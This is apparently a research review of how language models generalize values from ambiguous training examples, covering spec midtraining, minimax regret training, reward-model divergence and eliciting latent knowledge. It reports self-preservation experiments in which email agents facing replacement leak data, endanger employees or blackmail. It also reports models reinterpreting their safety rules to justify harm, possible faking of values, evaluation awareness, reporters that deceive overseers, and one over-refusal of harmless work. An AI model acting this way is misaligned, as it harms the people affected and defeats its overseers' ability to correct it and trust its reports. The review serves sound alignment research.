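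Puri and Prakash found an even stronger tendency toward the broad solution in reward models. They fine-tuned two leading open reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen, each on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as better. They matched the answers for length and wrote them in separate passes to minimize stylistic cues. They then tested the models on pairs written by a different language model, covering eight fields.

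Before this training, the reward model based on Llama never preferred the harmful answer. Afterwards, it preferred the harmful answer in 88% of pairs if the training examples were medical and 98% if they were financial. Results for the Qwen version were similar. Training on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was preferred raised the figure to only 9.5%, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the change. The Llama version's overall score on RewardBench 2, a standard test, fell by only about 5 points and was still higher than the original Qwen reward model's. A developer who relied on that score could easily miss this reversal.

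Fine-tuning on the same examples changed the language models less than the reward models built from them. The Llama language model's preference for harmful answers rose from 25% to between 54% and 71%, depending on the data and training method. One of the methods hardly changed the Qwen language model's preferences.

### How far the same extension reaches

If models tend strongly enough toward broad solutions, developers might be able to predict how a model will extend what it learns. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice in one field, then measured how often they gave unsafe advice in others. They did the same with sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). They varied the amount of data, the learning rate, the length of training and several other settings.

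For each pair of fields, the rates in the training field and the other field followed approximately the same line in all five models:

Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_training).

Here p is the share of answers that show the trained behavior, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The intercept α and slope β depend on the pair of fields. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of the questions in its training field would give them to about 31% in the other field, and a model at 84% in its training field would be at about 54%.

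The lines explained at least 90% of the variation in all 14 pairs in the main comparison. Predicting a model that was not used to fit the line was harder. In the median case, the prediction explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe advice. When OLMo-3-7B learned from advice on extreme sports and answered medical questions, its slope was 0.16, while the slopes for the other four models were between 0.39 and 0.66.

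Most changes to training moved a model along its line without changing the slope, so they reduced unsafe answers in other fields only when the model also learned less in the training field. But the slope did depend on which layers were updated. For unsafe advice, updating only the last three layers gave a lower slope than updating only the first three in all ten pairs of fields. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference. This suggests that, at least for unsafe advice, updating different layers is a practical way to get models that match on familiar questions but differ on others, which varying the usual settings did not achieve.

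These regular results seem hard to reconcile with the finding that insecure code consistently misaligned only two of 12 open models. One possible explanation is that models generalize more reliably to questions that resemble their training data. Nearly every model extends what it learned from medical advice to DIY advice, but a question about a betrayal has much less in common with insecure code. Puri and Prakash saw a similar pattern within a single reward model, which, after training on medical pairs, preferred the harmful answer in 88% of advice questions but only 17% of more open-ended ones. The figure was 69% for a question about a troublesome husband and close to zero for one about ruling the world. Insecure code may also be a weaker sign of bad intentions than dangerous medical advice, and no experiment here separates these explanations.

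Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, took released checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from different points in a single pretraining run of OLMo 3, a family of language models. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others became slightly safer, and the effect changed direction repeatedly as pretraining went on. They averaged their results over four seeds, so one unlucky run can't explain the reversals.

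They found similar jumps in simpler tests. In one, the prompt contained three arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the sequence answers 4. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion words and word fragments of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Accuracy on ten common data sets stayed stable throughout.

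Wen and colleagues tested several other explanations for the jumps in these simpler tests. The jumps also appeared when they measured the model's probabilities rather than its final answers. A single further training step made almost no difference, so the checkpoints were not just near a boundary between two behaviors. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints shrank the jumps but did not remove them. The researchers think that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity in the model, and that recent training data determine which one the model uses. They conjecture that a similar explanation applies to the reversals after fine-tuning on insecure code.

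The choice of checkpoint also affected how well safety training carried over. The researchers picked one checkpoint that did well on their simple tests and one that did badly, and gave both the same further training, which included 1,000 safety examples. They then wrote the beginnings of harmful answers and tested whether the models would continue them. The first checkpoint scored 53% for resistance and the second scored 21%. What a model learns from safety examples therefore depends partly on its state before it sees them. Model spec midtraining, which first trains a model on documents about its intended values, is based on the same premise.

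## Deciding which value a model takes from ambiguous examples, 2025 to 2026

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE find several rules that fit the training data and leave the choice between them for later. Other researchers try to resolve the ambiguity during training, to produce one model with the intended value. Model spec midtraining gives the model the intended principle in writing before it learns from examples. Minimax regret training searches for situations in which a wrong goal would lead to bad results, and trains the model on those.

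### Principles before examples

A model spec, or constitution, is a document in which a developer describes how a language model should behave. Developers usually teach this behavior by fine-tuning the model on example conversations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, argue that such examples often underspecify the intended behavior, especially when it depends on complex principles. The team, from Anthropic and its fellowship program, therefore added a stage before the examples:

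1. They write a spec that explains the intended values and the reasons for them.
2. They generate a large and varied collection of documents that discuss the spec.
3. They train a pretrained model on these documents, much as if they were more pretraining text.
4. They fine-tune the model on general conversations, so that it can act as an assistant.
5. They fine-tune it on examples of the intended behavior.

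The examples in the last step are as ambiguous as before. The documents are meant to change the model's inductive bias so that it generalizes from the examples as the spec describes.

Li and colleagues' simplest test used conversations in which an assistant states its preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a general liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all. The team wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained a separate Llama 3.1-8B model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

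The researchers then asked both models about subjects the conversations didn't cover. The first model consistently preferred more affordable items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The results are averages over four seeds, so one unusual run can't explain the difference.

To check whether the documents alone accounted for these values, Li and colleagues also trained models on the documents and general conversations but not on the cheese preferences. These models showed the values less strongly than the models trained on both the documents and the preferences.

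### Repeating the cheese experiment

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* tests the same point on six models. Let T measure how strongly a model shows a value. The researchers calculated

T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

Suppose a model gives affordable answers 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 55% with only the cheese training and 60% with only the document training. If the two effects add up, both together give 65% and the result is zero. If both together give 80%, the result is 15 percentage points, which means the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese training.

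| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | 0.160* |
| Gemma | 0.115* | 0.043* |
| OLMo | −0.008 | 0.092* |
| Qwen | −0.025 | 0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199* | 0.010 |
| Granite | 0.084* | 0.062* |

An asterisk means that the 95% confidence interval excludes zero, though only barely for Gemma's pro-American result. Seven of the twelve results are positive by this standard, but only Gemma and Granite show the effect for both values. Llama had the largest effect for pro-American values and no detectable effect for affordability. OLMo, Qwen and Mistral Nemo expressed stronger pro-American views after training on the documents alone than after training on both the documents and the cheese data. Their results are still positive because the cheese data weakened these views even more in models not trained on the documents.

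The replication used one seed per condition, and the researchers had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring code, so part of the inconsistency may be noise. The results still suggest that documents shift a model toward the value they describe more reliably than they determine what the model learns from ambiguous examples.

### An email agent that faces replacement

Li and colleagues also tested more serious behavior. In their scenarios, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning examples were much simpler, each a single question and answer. The spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model should be wary of thinking the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

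The comparison method, based on deliberative alignment, fine-tunes a model on good answers and the reasoning behind them. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions, averaged over four seeds.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Comparison method | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

*Stress-testing* remeasured the released models and found nearly the same rates for the comparison method. It found rates of 3% and 11% for the models trained on spec documents. The benefit is therefore large and well supported on Qwen2.5, but may be only a few percentage points on Qwen3.

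The advantage also depends on how many examples the developer has. Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the amount of document training fixed. Compared with the other method, training on the documents let Qwen2.5 reach a similar result with about 40 times fewer examples, and Qwen3 with about 10 times fewer. With the most examples, both methods brought Qwen3's rate close to zero, so this test can't show whether the documents still help at that point. They ran the test with only one seed.

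In a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that a model should learn the spec before it has any idea of itself. Otherwise it might conclude that its developers want it to display certain traits, and pretend to have them. One of the researchers replied that the method normally starts from a model without an assistant identity, as in the cheese experiment, but that the email tests used models that were already assistants because the researchers wanted to know whether the method would help models in actual use. A low rate of harmful actions in the email tests is consistent with both a model that has adopted the spec and one that is pretending, so the tests do not resolve that ambiguity.

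### Rules with and without reasons

A written rule can be ambiguous too. Li and colleagues compared three specs built around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added more detailed subrules, and a third explained the values behind the rules at about the same length. Both additions reduced harmful behavior. The researchers also counted how often a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action:

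| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explanations | 2% | 0% |

Explanations therefore did more than subrules to prevent this misreading. One plausible reason is that a subrule covers only the cases its writer thought of, while an explanation is also evidence against readings that would defeat the rule's purpose.

Training examples can also include the reasons for an action. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passes up an opportunity to do something unethical. Although the scenarios closely resembled those in the test, the rate of harmful actions fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that more often discussed the ethics of the situation reduced the rate to about 3%. An assistant that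 passes up a harmful action may have good values or may not have considered the action, so its behavior alone is weak evidence of its motive.

The same improvement came from training on a much smaller set of conversations in which the user, not the assistant, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. This is better evidence that the model learned a general lesson, because these conversations look much less like the test.

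### When 2% of the examples disagree

*Stress-testing* then examined how much contrary evidence the documents can withstand. It used an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. The clerk can either choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter, which ranks qualified crews by criteria such as how few voyages they have had that year. The charter never mentions price, so the researchers could set prices that made both rules pick the same crew in every fine-tuning example.

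Researchers trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents describing one motive or the other, then on 8,192 ambiguous examples. In some runs, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the other motive. They tested the models on cases in which the two rules pick different crews.

| Motive in the documents | Fine-tuning examples | Choices that fit the documents |
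|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favor the cheapest crew | 13% |
| Cheapest crew | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Cheapest crew | 2% favor the charter | 46% |

The first and third rows are the clearest demonstration so far that documents can determine which of two rules a model learns when both fit the same examples. The other rows show that a few conflicting examples can undo this. With 2% conflicting examples, the data are no longer ambiguous, since one rule fits all of them and the other only 98%. Training unsurprisingly moves toward the better fit, but developers of real systems can't realistically expect every example to be consistent with their principles.

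The result was milder in the email tests. When 2% of the examples contradicted the spec, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%. The rate was 65% without the spec documents, so they still helped a lot. When 20% of the examples contradicted the spec, the model was as harmful as before any of this training.

In the trading experiment, the model trained with 2% conflicting examples usually chose the cheapest crew, but it discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as the model trained without them. Interviewing them would not have revealed this change, so a developer would have to test the models' choices in cases where the rules conflict.

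In another version, the fine-tuning examples all followed the charter but involved only five of its seven clauses. Document training raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53%, and that of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses in general terms, without worked examples. This is a problem because the method is mainly meant to extend a value to cases that nobody has demonstrated.

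### Whether the effect lasts

Developers usually train a model further after teaching it values, and the evidence on whether the effect survives is mixed. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that the advantage from its documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction-tuning. In the trading experiment, replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous cases nearly erased the effect of the charter documents on a Gemma model. Versions that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

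OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models, on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose either a good or a bad action. The two kinds of document had different effects on questions close to the training material, but the difference mostly disappeared after training in reasoning. On tests of agents, neither version differed significantly from a model trained without such documents.

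Kutasov and colleagues had better results. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, and improvements from such documents persisted through reinforcement learning. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026), in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, adapted the approach to Google's Gemini 3 Flash and found that the later fine-tuning on conversations instilled positive traits robustly, including in unfamiliar situations.

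These experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most. It probably matters that OpenAI deliberately did no safety training after training its model on the documents, so the model had no examples of good behavior to interpret in light of them. Li and colleagues found that documents and examples worked much better together than separately.

### Why average reward tolerates a wrong goal

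Minimax regret training doesn't require anybody to write down the principle. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applied it to agents that learn from rewards. In one example, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so the mouse can learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.

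Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy with a high average reward over the training mazes. Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible result in a particular maze. If V(π, θ) is the average reward that policy π earns in maze θ, its regret is

G(π, θ) = max_{π′} V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ).

Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose highest regret in any maze is as low as possible:

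min_π max_θ G(π, θ).

Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 1, a perfect policy can always reach it, and the cheese is away from the corner in one maze in 1,000. The table compares three policies, one of which goes for the cheese but fails 2% of the time.

| Policy | Reward, cheese in corner | Reward, cheese elsewhere | Average reward | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reaches the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
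| Reaches the cheese 98% of the time | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Always goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 1 |

The corner policy's average reward is almost perfect and higher than that of the slightly clumsy policy with the right goal, but its highest regret is by far the worst of the three policies.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and training finds some policy within ε of the best average reward. If the share of revealing mazes is no larger than ε, that policy may pursue the wrong goal everywhere. Such a policy does as well as possible in the ordinary mazes and loses at most 1 in each revealing maze, so its average falls short of the best by at most ε.

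If a policy can see which maze it is in, the minimum possible value of its highest regret is zero, because a perfect policy has no regret in any maze. If training brings the highest regret to within ε of that minimum, the trained policy falls short of a perfect one by at most ε in every maze, and on average over any new mixture of those mazes. This limits the loss from any wrong goal the policy might learn, including goals nobody has thought of.

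Selecting the mazes with the lowest reward would include those where a wall blocks the way to the cheese. Training on these mazes is useless because every policy gets zero reward. Their regret is also zero, since no policy could have done better, so selecting for high regret avoids them.

### Searching for the revealing mazes

In practice, a second program, the adversary, keeps a collection of mazes in which the agent's estimated regret is high, and the agent trains on them. One version of the adversary can only reuse mazes it has already drawn from the training distribution. A more advanced version, ACCEL, also makes small changes to them.

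The researchers tried this in three environments. They varied the share of revealing mazes from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tested training distributions with none.

| Environment | Wrong goal | Share of revealing mazes that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys that open chests | Collect too many keys | About 10% |

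By comparison, it had been enough in a version of CoinRun for 2% of levels to be of this kind. When the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1% of mazes were revealing, and some did so with fewer. The adversary usually picked revealing mazes much more often than they occurred in the training distribution, as the theory predicts.

The best results came from ACCEL with exact regret, which the researchers calculated by solving each maze with a separate algorithm. This version was highly robust in all three environments, even when only one maze in 100,000 was revealing. Real tasks rarely have such an algorithm, so the researchers also tested an estimate that compares the agent's current reward with the highest it has ever earned in that maze. The estimate is too low if the agent has never done well there, even by accident.

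This caused a failure in the environment with keys and chests. In training, keys were usually scarce and chests plentiful, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the revealing mazes, keys were plentiful and chests scarce, and the agent seldom earned a high reward by chance. ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used the estimated regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed an estimate that is better at finding difficult levels, especially in larger environments, although it was meant to improve general performance, not to prevent wrong goals.

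The adversary also can't train the agent on situations it can't produce. When the training distribution contained no revealing mazes, ACCEL could still keep the agent from learning the wrong goal, but only if its changes to the mazes could move the cheese out of the corner.

### What each approach takes for granted

Model spec midtraining assumes that someone can put the intended principle into words. This is reasonable for affordability or a trading charter. Writing the principle down is harder when people disagree about a value, or when their own concept of it breaks down in a new situation, which is the case Armstrong worries about most. The model must also interpret the words as its developers meant them.

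Minimax regret doesn't require this, and the developer doesn't need to know which wrong goal the agent might learn. But the training environment must be able to produce situations that reveal the wrong goal, and the reward must be correct when they occur. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both assumptions and suggest that later methods could treat the goal as uncertain in rare situations.

The assumption about rewards is more serious for learned values. A game's code can check whether the mouse reached the cheese, but a reward model trained only on mazes with the cheese in the corner might have learned to reward reaching the corner. Under that reward, a mouse that goes straight to the corner has zero regret in every maze, wherever the cheese is, so the adversary can't find a maze that exposes the error. The method can correct an agent that learned the wrong goal from a good reward, but it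 can't correct errors in the reward model itself.

Neither approach gives a developer a list of the other ways the value could have generalized. The cheese experiment produced two readings of the same preferences because the researchers had thought of both and written a spec for each. The mazes an adversary picks might be clues to a wrong goal, but somebody would still have to work out what that goal is.

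## Could disagreement reveal how a learned value extends before deployment?

One way to look for other readings of a value is to compare existing models. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) compared models to find situations in which a written model spec is contradictory or unclear. This method is the closest existing practice to training copies that disagree about a value.

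The researchers started from 3,307 values that earlier work had found in Claude's conversations with users. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had three language models write requests that set the two values against each other. The models also wrote versions in which the user already leans toward one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 usable scenarios, including 300,000 that were different enough to be worth comparing. In one about whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones, Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for fairer prices, while GPT-4.1 emphasized profit.

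Twelve models answered the scenarios: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each scenario, Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale from 0 (the answer strongly opposes the value) to 6 (the answer strongly favors it), and the researchers used this scale to score the answers. They measured disagreement on a scenario x as

D(x) = max[SD(scores for value 1), SD(scores for value 2)],

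where SD is the standard deviation across the models. They counted a D of 1.5 or more as high, which requires at least two models to be 3 or more points apart. More than 220,000 scenarios produced a significant difference between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced a substantial split across most of them.

This measure detects an even split among models better than a single outlier. If six models score 1 and six score 5, D is 2. If eleven models score 0 and one scores 5, D is only about 1.4. That could be a problem when searching for unintended values, because the reading a developer most needs to know about may be rare. The researchers also looked at outliers separately, and some were clearly misconduct, such as telling an undecided voter which presidential candidate to choose.

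They then tested whether disagreement points to faults in a spec. Three language models judged, by majority vote, whether answers from the five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published spec. An answer failed if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Scenarios | All five answers comply | All five answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

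The last column is more informative. Five very different answers should usually include at least one that the spec allows, so when all five fail, the problem may lie in the spec. For example, its instruction to assume good intentions can conflict with its safety restrictions.

Agreement was less informative. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, but Zhang and colleagues see the request as a conflict between the spec's rules on accuracy and its rule that models should present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Comparing the answers would not have revealed this conflict, just as comparing training runs with different seeds doesn't reveal a shortcut that every run learns.

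The study also can't show that any particular training data set is ambiguous, because the models differ in much more than how they interpret a spec. For example, Claude Opus 4 refused a harmless request for a synthetic biology study plan because it runs with an extra filter for biological risks, not because a principle was ambiguous. In a blog post about the study, the researchers say that pretraining and other parts of development probably also contribute to the differences. Comparing copies of one model trained on the same data set would rule out most of these explanations. Penalizing the copies for agreeing could also bring out interpretations that ordinary training never produces.

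### A procedure for learned values

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) comes close to such a procedure with a method called ReQueST. To illustrate the problem, the paper describes a train that is heading toward some people and can switch to another track. A person's values could be read as a rule to harm as few people as possible, or as a rule never to redirect harm onto somebody who was safe.

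| People on current track | People on other track | Fewest harmed | Never redirect harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | switch | switch |
| 0 | 3 | stay | stay |
| 1 | 5 | stay | stay |
| 5 | 1 | switch | stay |

If training includes only situations like the first three, both readings fit every label. ReQueST would generate a situation like the fourth for the person to label before deployment.

It trains several reward models on the same labels and searches for a sequence of events τ that maximizes

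J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

Here J measures how much the reward models disagree, p is the probability of the sequence according to a model of the environment, and λ sets how realistic the sequence must be. The method also generates sequences with very high or very low predicted rewards, and sequences unlike earlier ones.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap that it almost never came near during training. ReQueST's questions covered places the agent had not visited, and the method learned to recognize every unsafe one. The deployed agent never entered the trap. Two simpler methods, whose questions covered only situations the agent had reached, produced agents that failed 75% of the time. However, a program that was always right answered the questions in these tests.

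The reward models in ReQueST differed only in their seeds. Combining its search with diversification gives the following procedure for a learned value:

1. Train several reward models that fit the same human preferences but disagree on unlabeled situations.
2. Collect or generate many more situations, including unusual ones.
3. Find the situations in which the reward models favor different actions.
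4. Show these disputes to people, along with the action each reward model favors.
5. Keep the reward model that people endorse, or add their answers to the training data and repeat the process.

Each step has a precedent, but a successful test on cows or mazes doesn't show that the same step would work for values.

### Writing down rival readings

The first step depends on which hypotheses training produces. A few reward models can't cover the exponentially many ways to judge a set of new situations, and a penalty for agreement tends to favor rules the network already learns easily.

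Developers might choose hypotheses more deliberately by writing them as principles. A developer could write several specs that each give a different reason for the same examples, and ask a language model to suggest more. They would then train one copy of a model with each spec and the same examples, as in the cheese experiment, and compare how the copies behave in new situations. This proposal is an inference from the results of Li and colleagues, who didn't test it as a way to search for ambiguities.

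Each copy would come with a description of its value, so a person would not have to work out what it had learned from a few disputed cases. The amount of training also looks manageable, since Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens (words and word fragments) of documents in their main tests, compared with trillions in pretraining.

But a spec can change a model's values whether or not the examples are ambiguous. The developer would therefore need to check that every copy still fits held-out examples equally well. Training a second set of copies on the documents alone would also help. If these disagreed just as much, the disagreement would reveal little about the examples. This method also couldn't find a reading that neither the developer nor the language model had written down, whereas a disagreement penalty might.

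### One situation in 100,000

Suppose the first step succeeds, and two reward models give different verdicts on one situation in 100,000. The probability that a random sample of n situations includes at least one dispute is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^n.

The probability is about 10% with 10,000 situations, 63% with 100,000, and 95% with 300,000. A language model that receives a billion requests a day would encounter about 10,000 such situations daily.

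Finding no dispute in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a dispute this rare exists should lower that only to about 47% after searching 10,000 situations without finding one. After searching 300,000 without finding one, they should lower it to about 5%.

Rare disagreements are an even bigger problem while the reward models are still in training, because training them to diverge requires situations on which the readings conflict. With a lower bound of one in 100,000, ACE would select no such situations from a batch of fewer than 100,000. The sampling calculation assumes that somebody has already found both readings.

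A larger sample also doesn't help if its source never produces a case on which the models disagree. Conversations with a chatbot, for example, may never include a situation in which the model controls a power grid.

Statistical forecasts can estimate risks somewhat beyond the requests tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test request produces a harmful answer, then extrapolate from the highest probabilities. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a probability of 0.1%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1%. Their formula would predict about 5% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model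 Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for unseen requests using a related approach.

A developer could perhaps forecast disagreement between reward models in the same way. The forecast would estimate how severe the worst disagreements will be but wouldn't show what they are about. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, so the forecast can't cover kinds of situations missing from the sample.

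### Generating the situations instead

Developers can generate rare situations deliberately instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. If a generator makes disagreement between models 1,000 times as common, raising it to one situation in 100, then 300 situations are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one where the models disagree. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they combined random pairs of values to produce trade-offs, most of which few real users would ask for.

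*Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes generating scenarios around a few important decisions, such as whether a model should help a user copy its weights out of the developer's control. The essay also notes that some new cases are further from the training data than others. A model that has learned to recognize forks with three and five tines will probably recognize one with four, but might fail on a wooden fork with two. A generator can fill gaps between familiar cases fairly easily, but it is less likely to produce cases that differ in a way nobody has considered.

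The evidence is mixed on whether generators can produce the cases a developer needs to check. In one ReQueST experiment, a digit classifier started with only the digits 5 to 9 and had to learn 0 to 4 from labeled images made by a generator. But the researchers had trained the generator on all ten digits, so it didn't have to invent the missing ones. In the specification stress test, the language models refused to write many high-risk scenarios, so the data set contains relatively few scenarios involving serious biological and chemical risks, which are some of the ones a developer would most want to check.

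Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) got a more encouraging result in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, where they tested ReQueST with real people in a three-dimensional game. The agent had to collect apples without falling off a cliff. People spent 160 hours exploring the game to provide data for a simulator, and 10 hours rating clips that the simulator generated. The agent committed 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts in training than an ordinary one. When the researchers removed every recording of a fall from the simulator's training data, the agent's safety didn't change significantly. A simulator can therefore help people prevent a failure that is missing from its training data, at least when the data includes approaches to the cliff. However, this version of ReQueST showed people the clips with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, and didn't search for disagreement.

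A developer who doesn't know how future situations will differ from the training ones also can't easily tell how realistic the queries should be. In the trap experiment, ReQueST did best when λ was zero and its queries could include places the agent had no way to reach. In a car-racing game, it did best with strictly realistic sequences, because people would find unrealistic ones hard to judge and the test situations resembled the training ones.

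If a developer compares complete language models rather than reward models, models that suspect they are being tested may not behave as they would in deployment, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns. However, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that simulated deployments brought measures of this awareness to within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use.

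### Distinctions the model hasn't learned yet

Even if the right situation is in the sample, the reward models may be unable to represent what distinguishes it from other situations. Suppose several heads share one backbone that produces the same features for a happy person and for a convincing fake. Each head then gives both situations the same score, no matter how strongly training pushes the heads to disagree. The goals "make humans happy" and "make videos of happy humans" might produce different scores only after a later model learns to tell the two situations apart.

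Armstrong calls this model splintering. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of an otherwise well-behaved future model that notices humans are only a small share of the beings whose welfare matters. Its earlier training may not have determined how it should weigh the other beings' welfare.

The problem is smaller for models with extensive pretraining. Language models are pretrained on text about trolley problems and many other situations that never appear in a set of practical user requests. In these cases, as with CLIP and the tanks, the model probably already has the necessary concept, and the search only has to find a head that uses it.

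To account for new concepts, developers could repeat the search whenever a model becomes substantially more capable. They would probably need to do so anyway, since Wen and colleagues found that the same fine-tuning data can have opposite effects on nearby checkpoints. But repeating the search before each release would not cover what a system learns after deployment.

### Two reporters that agree in training

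Rahtz and colleagues assume that a person can recognize when a clip shows danger or the approach to it. The assumption is reasonable for a cliff but fails when the evidence is misleading.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after a series of actions. Its reporter uses the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer.

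At least two reporters fit this training perfectly. The "direct translator" reports what the predictor has inferred about the diamond. The "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happens | In training? | Person watching the video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | yes | "It's there" | "It's there" | "It's there" |
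| A robber visibly takes it | yes | "It's gone" | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A robber takes it and feeds the camera a false picture | no | "It's there" | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

Suppose diversification finds both reporters, and the developer asks a person to settle the disputed case in the last row. The person sees a diamond and picks the human simulator. More labels would make this worse, because every successful deception adds another label that favors the wrong reporter. The guarantee of active learning doesn't apply because these labels are wrong.

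Errors in the original training labels have a similar effect. If people were sometimes fooled when labeling the training data, the human simulator fits the labels better than the direct translator does. With enough such errors, a search restricted to models that fit the labels nearly as well as possible would miss the direct translator.

The person doesn't have to rely on the video, though. The reporters' disagreement is a sign that something may be wrong, and somebody could go to the vault and look. A developer who understands how the two reporters differ can also choose between them without labels. The one that reports the diamond missing is probably the direct translator. Daniels and colleagues used similar reasoning to choose between ACE's heads in their measurement-tampering tests. Christiano and colleagues point out that the question about the diamond is straightforward, so people could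 easily answer it if they had the facts.

Diversification may not find the direct translator at all. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes common ideas among 197 proposed solutions and how each could fail. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers and make up a story that fits the video. Such a reporter would often disagree with the human simulator without being any more truthful, so a disagreement penalty has the same weakness.

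Another idea was to give many reporters different random parts of the predictor's information, in the hope that some would answer truthfully. This could fail if simulating a human takes much less information than translating directly, because nearly every part large enough for the direct translator would then be large enough for the human simulator too.

These are worst-case objections. The center wants a method that works however the predictor represents the world, so it rejects any proposal with a single plausible failure. Diversification might still find the direct translator in many real systems, and ACE's results on measurement tampering with small models give some reason for optimism.

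### When the facts don't settle it

People can know all the facts and still disagree about a value. In one scenario from the specification stress test, a user asks a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis. A model refused, and two of the judges disagreed about whether the spec allowed the refusal. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that a conscientious assistant could object on the user's behalf, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged that users were entitled to have their own material rewritten.

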